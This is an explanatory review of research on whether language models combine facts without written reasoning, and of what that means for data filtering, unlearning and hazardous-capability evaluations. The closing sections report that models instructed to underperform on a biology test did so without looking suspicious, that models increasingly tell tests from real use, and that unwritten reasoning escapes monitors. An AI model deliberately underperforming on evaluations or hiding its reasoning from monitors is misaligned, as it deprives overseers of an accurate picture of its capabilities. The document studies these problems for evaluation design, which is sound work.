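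The plausible range around a direct score of 15% is about 9% to 23% with 120 questions, and 3% to 38% with 20. Gates widen the range because they remove questions, so an evaluator who expects 40% of questions to fail the gate has to start with many more than the test needs.

### What current models can do without written steps

In *Physics of Language Models*, models with up to 8 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing on an open-book question about birth years. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group.

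These models were capable by other measures. The best of the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored 62% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its design matched Llama 3.1 of the same size on standard benchmarks after training on a fifteenth as much text. A model can evidently score well on a knowledge test with almost no ability to combine two facts directly, even when it is given both. But these models had only basic training, in 2025, and according to the paper, larger ones may well learn the skill.

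Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each hop and repeated the question and the tables in the prompt. Without written steps, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop questions. It could match strings exactly from one table to the next, so the result shows that it can follow a chain without written steps, but not that it can do so with facts from memory.

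From memory, the same kind of model does much worse. Greenblatt's closed-book questions link facts such as the age at which someone died, the element with that atomic number, or the winner of a prize in a given year. His best results for three models were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include the gain from filler numbers. GPT-4's two-hop score is close to GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES, although the questions were different. Most of Greenblatt's bridge entities are numbers, which are the closest match to the years that the 2024 models failed on. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% therefore suggests real progress.

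To prevent shortcuts, he designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and he avoided descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president", for instance, appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that a question about that president's birthday hardly needs two hops. He also checked that the model knew the individual facts. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the composite questions when it could reason in writing. It scored lower than Opus 4 when it had to answer directly, but because it knew nearly all the facts, nearly all of its errors came from failing to combine them.

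The choice of facts still affects scores. On a version of the test with better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it is unusually good at recalling prize winners, and the second version left them out.

Models are much better at looking up two facts independently than at looking up one fact that depends on another. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Opus 4.5 got 86%. When he asked for the element whose atomic number was such a sum, their scores fell to 36% and 7%. Either model can easily name an element from its atomic number, but here it had to finish the addition first.

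Direct answering can also be measured by task length. In a December 2025 post, read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), Greenblatt estimated how long people would need for mathematics problems that a model answering directly gets right half the time. For Opus 4.5, the figure was 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times. Greenblatt thought these estimates were roughly reasonable but would have preferred to check them against real people.

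The trend may have accelerated since. Early signs in 2026 suggested about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. Subramani suspected that the model had seen the test problems in training, so in September 2026 he wrote 24 new questions, most of them chains of facts, and gave each to GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning for any of the answers. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

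One group of questions shows the effect of adding hops. Each asks for a chemical element whose atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the questions differ in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
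| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

In what he describes as an informal test, Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Asking one question 20 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not how well it answers others. Some of the lower scores could come from guessing, because most surnames have between four and nine letters, which leaves only a handful of likely elements to choose from. Guessing can't explain Astra's 100% on another question, which asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Sol scored 0% on that question.

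The results also show that a time limit derived from mathematics problems is a poor guide to performance on chains of facts. The mathematics problems suggested a limit of 30 minutes, but Subramani estimates that a person who knew all the facts could answer the questions Astra got wrong in under two minutes.

He thinks the reported looping of Astra's layers may explain the improvement, which would agree with Zhang and colleagues' results for small looped networks. He adds that a second pass can carry over much more information than a single written word. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would, so a larger model could have the same effect. Subramani's test cannot separate these explanations, because Astra and Sol may differ in many ways besides looping.

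Astra still failed a decoding puzzle in which Subramani showed it one coded message with its solution and asked it to decode another. Neither Astra nor Sol solved the puzzle in any of 20 attempts.

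## Hazardous knowledge filtered out or unlearned

Sometimes a model can't answer a question because its developer deliberately removed the knowledge. Data filtering removes documents on a topic before training, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. The developer then tests the model, hoping for a low score. But a model will also score low if it has kept all the pieces of the knowledge and can't combine them in one pass, and anyone who lets it write out its steps may still get the answer.

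### Three ways for a fact to be missing

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to know where Russ's spouse was born.

In the first case, the filter removes every document that gives Hay's birthplace, and the birthplace can't be inferred from the rest of the training data. The model can write "Russ is married to Hay", but then it has to guess where Hay was born, because written steps can't supply a fact it never learned. They may still raise a multiple-choice score. If the model has learned which country Hay comes from, it may be able to rule out two of four towns, which would raise its chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a half.

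In the second case, the filter removes only the combined statement, "Russ's spouse was born in Showing", and leaves the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents. A model that answers directly will probably fail, because facts learned separately are hard to combine in a single pass. The developer may then conclude that the filter worked. But the same model may well answer correctly if it writes out its steps, as the models trained on invented couples did.

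In the third case, the birthplace is missing from the training data but present in the prompt, because a user typed it in or a search tool found it. The model only has to read the fact and connect it to what it remembers about Russ. Filtering can't prevent this, since reading is a general skill. Written steps can help the model make the connection.

Real filters produce a mixture of the first two cases, because they remove documents and a single fact may appear in many documents. If a filter leaves a model with a random 80% of the atomic facts in some area, the model has all the facts it needs for 51% (0.8³) of the questions that require three. If only 20% of the facts remain, that figure falls below 1%. Thorough filtering should therefore hurt composite questions more than simple ones, and written steps would do little to help because the model would lack most of the facts to combine. If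 the filter misses many facts, written steps could recover a good deal of the lost performance.

### Models trained on filtered text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either ordinary or filtered text, using 550 billion tokens for each model. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which was 8% to 9% of documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, so only 5% of that stage's documents were removed.

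To measure what the models still knew, the researchers used a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions. Experts wrote the questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, testing related knowledge that is harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

The test has a serious flaw, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger models only the answer options, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right. The researchers set those questions aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

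They also used a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers measure how probable the model finds each of the four answers, correct for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. This worked for 1,076 of the questions. The last column of the table gives the score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge:

| Training text | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 | Cloze test | General knowledge |
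|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% | 45% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% | 27% | 45% |

On the full set, always picking the longest answer scores higher than both filtered models, which score 40% and 41%. An evaluator who saw only the models' scores might conclude that they had kept much of the knowledge, since both are well above chance. On the cloze test, the same models score about as well as guessing.

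The filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% on the robust questions are harder to interpret. They could reflect some remaining knowledge, but the screening removed only the items that all three larger models could guess without reading the question. By subtraction, those models would still guess 27% to 34% of the remaining 868 correctly. The filtered models scored barely higher than the best of these, so their scores are weak evidence that they knew anything about the subject.

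A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed the documents that would have taught it how multiple-choice tests work. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

The main experiments include no step-by-step condition. The cloze test compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model writes nothing, and none of the models had received the usual chatbot training. The researchers tried other kinds of elicitation, such as first showing the model 16 solved questions, but all the published scores are for direct answers. They show that the filtered models could not produce the answers immediately. Most of the missing knowledge probably belongs to the first case,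 since the filters removed whole documents on the subject, including those with the atomic facts, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Further training gives better evidence of whether a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones that had received a safeguard after training, designed to disrupt the model's processing of the subject. When they trained both kinds on text unrelated to biology, the safeguard quickly stopped working, so the unfiltered models had evidently retained the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, and even long training on relevant text restored relatively little, which suggests that these models lacked the facts.

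Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic. Filtering lowered the score on questions from the same collection from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Both descriptions are correct, but the second alone could easily suggest a larger change. The test used solved examples in the prompt and counted the model's top answer, so this too is a direct score. The unfiltered score was so close to chance that the model had little knowledge for a filter to remove or for written steps to reveal.

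Their results also show that a filter's effect is hard to predict. The researchers compared six classifiers on documents written by a language model. When they added the classifier that did best as a second check on real training text, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one.

### Putting the missing fact in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested the third case with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. A language model wrote the questions so that a non-expert would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one in the closed-book version but performed well in the open-book version, which included the abstract.

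The filter had therefore removed facts but not the ability to use them. Unlike the filter, the safeguard added after training also made it harder for a model to answer when the abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model with this safeguard did badly on both versions of the test. None of the defences withstood further training combined with an open-book prompt.

The open-book questions were easy by design, since each abstract contained the answer. A good score shows that a model can find a stated fact in a short text. A real task might require it to search for several facts, judge which sources are reliable and connect what it finds. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that human experts search the web for answers in their field more effectively than non-experts do. A model that knows nothing about a field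 may have the same disadvantage as a non-expert, but Casper and colleagues know of no study that tests this in large models.

Such a model may also add little, because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly. This objection is good if the answer is in one document, but weaker if the answer requires combining several, because the model would then do some of the combining.

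### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise. If an article about farming contains one sentence about vaccines, the filter either removes the whole article or keeps the sentence. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 on English documents and found that it had learned some basic French from the few French phrases in them.

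Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical words in its training text but never learned to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the loss of medical ability in three ways:

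| Test | What the model has to do | Result for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Text loss | Predict the next token in medical articles | An unfiltered model could do as well with a 7,000th of the training computation |
| Multiple choice | Answer questions from medical examinations | About chance on two examinations |
| Free response | Answer common health questions in its own words | Correctness at least ten times lower |

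The first and third rows give results for the stronger versions of token filtering. For document filtering, the figure in the first row was about a 30th. Token filtering also damaged biology less for the same loss of medicine.

The figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts medical prose. A model that has never learned the vocabulary will predict such prose badly, regardless of what it could work out from definitions. The multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring knowledge, but the models answered them without reasoning step by step first. In the free-response test, the models could write whole sentences but weren't prompted to reason, and models of this size would probably have gained little from doing so. Some of their answers were circular, and others were fluent but false. The main tests therefore don't compare direct and step-by-step answering.

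Rathi and Radford distinguish between removing knowledge and removing a capability. Their classifier identifies text about medicine, but a developer wants to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of that text may look like chemistry or statistics, and a good classifier of medical text would let it through.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse for much larger models, which may learn from the few examples that slip past a filter. They also see an advantage if a large model has to write out many steps to reason about a subject it was not taught, because a monitoring system then has more text in which to notice the attempt. This advantage would not apply to a model that could do the same reasoning without writing it out.

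### Inferring what the filter left out

The second case would cover a great deal of knowledge if removed facts often followed from the ones that remained. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this is a basic problem for any attempt to control a model by removing knowledge. They divide knowledge into basic facts, which they call axioms, and derived concepts, which they call theorems, and illustrate the difference with animals:

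- An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- An animal that is big and striped and gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer removes every mention of tigers from a model's training data. The model still needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, and "cat" to recognise cats, so it keeps everything that defines a tiger. If a user then describes a big, striped cat in the prompt and names it, the model can reason about it as if it had been trained on tigers. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". It works even on a model that was never trained on the word "tiger", so a better unlearning method would not help. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

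The paper presents an argument and no experiments, and the argument is strongest where knowledge is a matter of definition. In its example, a tiger is nothing more than its features. Hay's birthplace, however, can't be worked out from other facts about Hay. Much practical knowledge is like the birthplace, because people found it by measuring or by trial and error. The user in the tiger example also has to know what a tiger is to describe one, so the example belongs to the third case. The argument would apply to the second case if the model combined the features without a description, and Shumailov and colleagues admit that it is hard to foresee what a set of harmless facts will together imply.

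*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives experimental evidence that models can infer facts that no training document states. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the approximate distances and directions between these and other cities, with about 5,000 examples for each renamed city. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would reveal which city a code name stood for.

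The researchers then asked what City 50337 was. The model had to answer immediately, with none of the distances in the prompt, and it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a two-hop question whose first fact appeared nowhere in the training data. When asked which food people commonly eat in the hidden city, it gave the right option a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

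This result differs from the experiments with invented couples, in which models could not combine two facts that they had been trained on many times. This is probably because the training rewarded different things. Treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris helps a network predict thousands of distances correctly. Nothing in the sentence "Russ is married to Hay" rewards the network for treating "Russ's spouse" as another name for Hay. The network had also learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, just as models had already learned the second fact in the questions about favourite programming languages.

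The model did not write out its reasoning in this experiment either. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, but they did not let it reason in writing about the distances. They suggest testing this in later work. Someone with a map could find the city from three distances, so a model that wrote out its reasoning might well have succeeded.

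The results have several limits:

- The training data consisted of nothing but clues about a handful of hidden things. Ordinary text would scatter a few clues among millions of irrelevant documents.
- Performance was unreliable. In another task, models learned simple arithmetic functions from examples. When they had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.
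- The hidden thing was always something the model already knew, such as a city or a simple function. The experiment does not show that a model can infer something new to it.

The researchers concluded in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to do this with knowledge that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted, and the direct scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra on chains of facts suggest that newer models are much better at reasoning without written steps. The 2024 conclusion is therefore not much reassurance about today's models.

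### Unlearned facts and multi-hop questions

Filtering is expensive to test because each version of the filter requires training a new model. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so researchers can ask it the same questions before and after. In most tests they ask for the unlearned fact directly, but a model that has really lost a fact should also fail composite questions that depend on it.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, checked whether it does. They made two models unlearn several hundred facts about the real world together, and then asked questions that linked these facts to others. The questions had 2.3 hops on average, and usually only one of the facts had been a target of unlearning. The table shows the results for a method that trains a model away from the unwanted answers while retraining it on other facts:

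| Questions | Llama 3.1, before → after | Phi-3.5 Mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned facts, asked directly | 99% → 67% | 89% → 37% |
| Multi-hop questions that need an unlearned fact | 98% → 90% | 81% → 89% |
| Other facts, asked directly | 99% → 94% | 88% → 73% |
| Multi-hop questions about other facts | 98% → 95% | 82% → 90% |

If the multi-hop questions depended on the unlearned facts, a model should not answer them correctly more often than it can state those facts. Llama's 90% on the multi-hop questions is far above its 67% on the facts themselves, so it must have either kept facts that it no longer gave when asked directly, or reached many of the answers without them. Phi improved on the multi-hop questions, but it improved by about as much on the questions about other facts, so the retraining probably helped it with this type of question in general.

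The second explanation is plausible because questions about real people often allow shortcuts, such as guessing a continent from a person's name.

These percentages probably overstate what Llama could do in practice. They show how often the right answer came first when the researchers probed the model's predictions. By that measure, Llama could answer 98% of the multi-hop questions before any unlearning, which is hard to reconcile with the low direct scores of much larger models in other studies. When Llama wrote its own answers, they shared only 29% of their wording with the correct ones. Unlearning left that 29% unchanged as well, so by both measures it hardly affected the multi-hop questions.

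Unlearning more facts at once lowered the multi-hop scores. Scores on questions about other facts fell by a similar amount, so the method probably damaged the model's general performance.

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses intermediate steps. A program splits each multi-hop question into single-hop questions, and the system declines to answer if the unlearned model is unsure about any of them. This relies on unlearning's effect on single-hop questions. It controls the system's output but removes no further knowledge from the model.

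A larger test gives a less tidy picture. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six unlearning methods to three models and asked about the unlearned facts in seven ways: directly, and through six kinds of reasoning. One kind is the familiar chain. Others include ruling out alternatives and reasoning back from a consequence that turned out to be false. They measure forgetting relative to the original model:

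$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 36%, for example, forget quality is 60%. A negative value means that the model got better. These are some of the results:

| Model and method | Direct question | Chain | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gradient ascent | 72% | 83% | 33% | 89% |
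| Llama 3.1, task vector | 59% | 64% | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1, PALU | 21% | 11% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B, NPO | 59% | 66% | 16% | 42% |

Chain questions showed less forgetting than direct questions in 10 of the 18 model-method combinations, and more in the other 8. So multi-hop questions don't consistently reveal knowledge that direct questions miss. The result depends on the method, the model and the kind of question. An evaluator who tested the task-vector method with only direct and chain questions would report about 60% forgetting, and would miss that questions requiring reasoning back show less than half as much.

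A correct answer to one of these questions doesn't always show that the model retained the fact, because a question that rules out alternatives may help it find the answer. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced shortcuts. The negative values raise a similar doubt, because one method made Llama better at three of the six kinds of reasoning about the facts it was supposed to forget. This suggests that the training changed how the model answers as well as what it knows.

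The opposite error is also possible, because unlearning can damage a model's reasoning so that it fails composite questions even if it has kept every fact. The unlearning method PALU halved Llama's score on a separate set of reasoning tasks. Another method left Llama's reasoning almost intact but removed little of the knowledge. None of the six methods did well at forgetting, preserving reasoning and resisting recovery all at once. Recovery methods brought back part of the unlearned knowledge in most cases, often more of it for multi-hop questions than for direct ones.

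Qian and colleagues also describe a stricter goal from earlier work, called deep unlearning, in which the model must not be able to deduce the target fact from the facts it keeps. To forget where Russ's spouse was born, it would also have to forget either the marriage or Hay's birthplace. This deals with the second case directly, but the developer has to remove facts that are harmless in themselves and that the model may need to answer other questions.

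### Filtering and written steps in the same experiment

An experiment could train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then test both on the same composite questions with and without written reasoning steps. Suppose the unfiltered model scored 20% without steps and 80% with them, while the filtered model scored 5% without steps. That 5% alone would not show whether the filter had removed the facts themselves or mainly the statements that connect them. If steps raised the filtered model's score only to 10%, the filter would have removed the facts. If they raised it to 70%, the filter would have removed mainly the connecting statements.

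None of the filtering studies described here reports such a comparison, and no other study that does has turned up. The idea that written steps could restore what filtering removed is therefore an inference from experiments with invented facts and small networks.

A light filter could lower a model's direct score a great deal and its step-by-step score much less. A filter that looks for the most explicit documents will tend to remove those that bring several related facts together and leave those that mention only one. The remaining text then resembles the local data that Prystawski and colleagues used, where written steps helped most.

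But written steps help only if the model can choose the right ones. Yin and Wang's models had learned every link in a chain but almost never wrote the links in the right order without a worked example. A model may learn which facts belong together from documents that combine them, so a filter that removes those documents could also make it harder for the model to choose the right steps. A broad filter like the ones O'Brien and colleagues used also removes many of the facts themselves, so the inference is much weaker for such a filter.

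In their survey, Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can arise in practice from harmless data that passes a filter. The evidence on filtering is mixed even apart from this question. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced knowledge of a whole scientific field, while others found little effect for narrower topics or for one of OpenAI's openly available models. Casper and colleagues call for experiments with realistic filters on frontier models to find out how much harmless data, and of what quality, it would take for dangerous capabilities to arise, and whether the answer changes as models grow.

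## Running and reading hazardous-knowledge evaluations

The tests that developers run before releasing a model don't supply the comparison missing from the filtering studies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes such tests as procedures for finding out if a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The filtering studies mostly reported scores for direct answers, while system cards mostly report scores for models that reason in writing by default, so the results are hard to compare.

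### Two test formats

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), released in 2024, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers use it to check quickly whether filtering or unlearning has had an effect, and O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that recent models answered 84.8% of a sample of 400 questions correctly, so scores have little room to rise.

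Other tests have the same problem. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer give any information, and that recent gains come mostly from the difficult tasks.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a hard test of the practical knowledge that people need when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Each of its 322 questions comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many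 virology skills*.

This format makes guessing much less useful. Four statements allow 15 possible selections, so a blind guess is right about 7% of the time, and with ten statements that falls to about 0.1%. The format also magnifies differences in skill. If a model judges each of seven statements correctly 81% of the time, independently, it gets the whole question right 23% of the time. At 93% per statement, it gets the whole question right 60% of the time.

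An easier format can hide such differences. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared two ways of running VCT. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct answer to each question, on a slightly different set of questions. When they had to find all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

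### What current reports state and omit

The table shows how developers and evaluators described some of their 2026 tests. "Not stated" means the test's written description does not give the information.

| Test and model | Written reasoning | Tools | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of biology questions, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Setting not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| VCT, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | Yes, at the "xhigh" setting | Not stated | At least 10 runs |
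| VCT, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Possible, setting not stated | Not stated | Number not stated |
| Designing biological sequences, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Allowance of a million tokens | Programming tools and a graphics processor, for two hours | 8 |
| Analysing compiled programs, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Setting not stated | The model can inspect and probe the programs | 1 and 4 |
| Finding flaws in well-protected software, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, at the "Ultra" setting | Web access, research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents | No fixed number |

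None of these descriptions includes a direct score. OpenAI's card reports one direct test, but it is on mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute ran it to find out how much Astra can work out without leaving reasoning for a monitoring system to read. The test produced the estimate of about 30 minutes for problems solved without written steps.

The names of test conditions can be misleading. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "reasoning only" condition for a task in which the model predicts laboratory results. In this condition, the model lacked only a specialised protein model and extra training data. It still had a graphics processor, standard software and an allowance of two million tokens, so the condition is very different from direct answering.

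Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI uses its biology tests as indicators for both subjects because it considers the potential harm from biology greater. Anthropic relies on expert reviewers for chemistry. Two rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0.

The cybersecurity tests measure what a model can do more than what it knows, so tools and repeated attempts are part of the design. When OpenAI gave each model four attempts at analysing compiled programs and counted the best one, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Even so, a success may come from memory. In one task on another benchmark, Astra failed using the software flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different flaw that was already public. OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect score on that benchmark may be inflated.

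Refusals make question scores harder to interpret, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests may decline test questions that it could answer. On an OpenAI set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63% before adjustment and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. This implies 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, so Astra exceeds it under either scoring rule but not on the unadjusted score.

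Leaving out refusals can also distort scores, because the remaining questions may be unusually easy or hard. SecureBio found that only Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a set of general molecular biology questions, but Opus 4 had refused more than half of them. In other tests, SecureBio found replies that began with a refusal and then gave a partly correct answer, so deciding what counts as a refusal takes some judgement.

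Evaluators can instead test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic did this for several tests of Mythos 5.1, using an earlier snapshot of the model. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that some of its weaknesses were more pronounced than in the final model.

Small differences between models mean little if the setup can change them. When Anthropic updated its version of VCT to support written reasoning at different levels of effort, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. The two versions rank the models in opposite order, but Anthropic does not consider the score changes meaningful.

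Reed and colleagues checked three system cards from spring 2025 against a reporting standard called STREAM, choosing them because they were among the most detailed at the time. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion was wrong. Casper and colleagues note that system cards also often leave out how much training data a developer filtered.

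### A test that separates the explanations

The experiments on invented facts, filtering and unlearning suggest a test with six parts:

1. **Check the atomic facts.** The evaluator asks for each fact separately, in several wordings, as in the double-gate protocol.
2. **Ask the same composite questions directly and step by step.** The wording, tools and number of attempts stay the same. The evaluator records each question's result under both conditions and lists refusals separately.
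3. **Add irrelevant steps as a control.** The model writes about as much text as in the step-by-step condition, but about something else, much as in the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues. Filler alone can raise scores, so the gain from useful steps is the improvement over this control.
4. **Add an open-book version.** The prompt supplies every fact that a question needs. The score estimates how well the model would do if it knew everything, which makes it a ceiling for the closed-book test.
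5. **Use matched questions on a harmless subject.** These should have the same number of hops, the same answer format and similar kinds of bridge entity. They measure how well the model combines facts in general.
6. **Record which facts shared a document in training.** This is possible only if the evaluator has access to the training data. It shows which direct successes the model could owe to an association between the first entity and the answer.

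The fourth part creates a security problem, since an open-book test on a hazardous subject would collect sensitive facts in one place. Evaluators can avoid this by using harmless proxy facts from the same field. SecureBio's molecular biology test could be a starting point for the fifth part, because it is modelled on VCT but covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. GPT-5.5 scored 56% on that test and 52% on VCT, but nobody has matched the two sets for the number of facts each question requires, so the four-point difference is weak evidence about missing knowledge.

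Suppose an evaluator gives this test to a model trained on filtered text and gets the following results, with guesses already removed:

| Measure | Harmless matched questions | Questions on the filtered subject |
|---|---|---|
| Composite questions for which the model knows every fact | 90% | 30% |
| Direct score | 25% | 8% |
| Score with irrelevant steps | 30% | 10% |
| Step-by-step score | 80% | 26% |
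| Open-book score with steps | 92% | 90% |

The open-book scores are nearly equal, so the model can combine facts about the filtered subject when it has them, and it isn't refusing to discuss the subject. When it reasons in steps, it correctly answers 89% of the harmless questions whose facts it knows (80 of every 90) and 87% of the filtered-subject questions whose facts it knows (26 of every 30). Missing facts therefore explain nearly all of the difference between its overall scores of 80% and 26%.

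The explanation would have to be different if the model knew every fact needed for 90% of the questions in both columns but still scored only 26% on the filtered subject. The model might be choosing the wrong steps, refusing to put the facts together or deliberately underperforming. An evaluator who had only the two step-by-step scores could not tell this model from the first one.

### Reading the two scores together

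The direct and step-by-step scores can form four patterns, each of which has more than one explanation:

| Pattern | What it supports | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores low | The model lacks facts that it needs, or can't combine them even with steps | Refusal, deliberate underperformance, a confusing answer format, too few tokens, or a poor choice of steps |
| Only the step-by-step score high | The model knows the facts but needs to write the intermediate ones down | Steps helped it rule out wrong options, the prompt gave away part of the method, or it declined to answer without reasoning |
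| Both scores high | The model can produce the answers immediately | It memorised the test, used shortcuts, learned the facts from shared documents, or reasoned where the evaluator couldn't see |
| Only the direct score high | The model has stored the answers, and writing steps introduces mistakes | It refused once it had reasoned about the request, ran out of tokens, or gave its answer in a form that the marking missed |

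When both scores are low, an evaluator can find the cause by looking at the other parts of the test. A low score on atomic facts suggests missing knowledge, though refusal and deliberate underperformance can also cause it. A low open-book score suggests that the model has trouble reading the material or combining facts, or is unwilling to do the task. If the model also scores low on the harmless questions, that suggests it has trouble with this type of question in general.

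Deliberate underperformance is particularly hard to rule out because a model can get only some answers wrong on purpose. When OpenAI instructed its models to underperform on WMDP, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A score of 68.9% would not look suspicious to someone who had never seen the higher one. The experiment shows that the models can underperform when told to, but not that they do it on their own.

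Models may also have opportunities to underperform on these evaluations. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. One countermeasure is to look for signs of underperformance in the transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of having another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This check can catch only what shows in the text, so it is useful to also train the model further on unrelated material, which exposed suppressed knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

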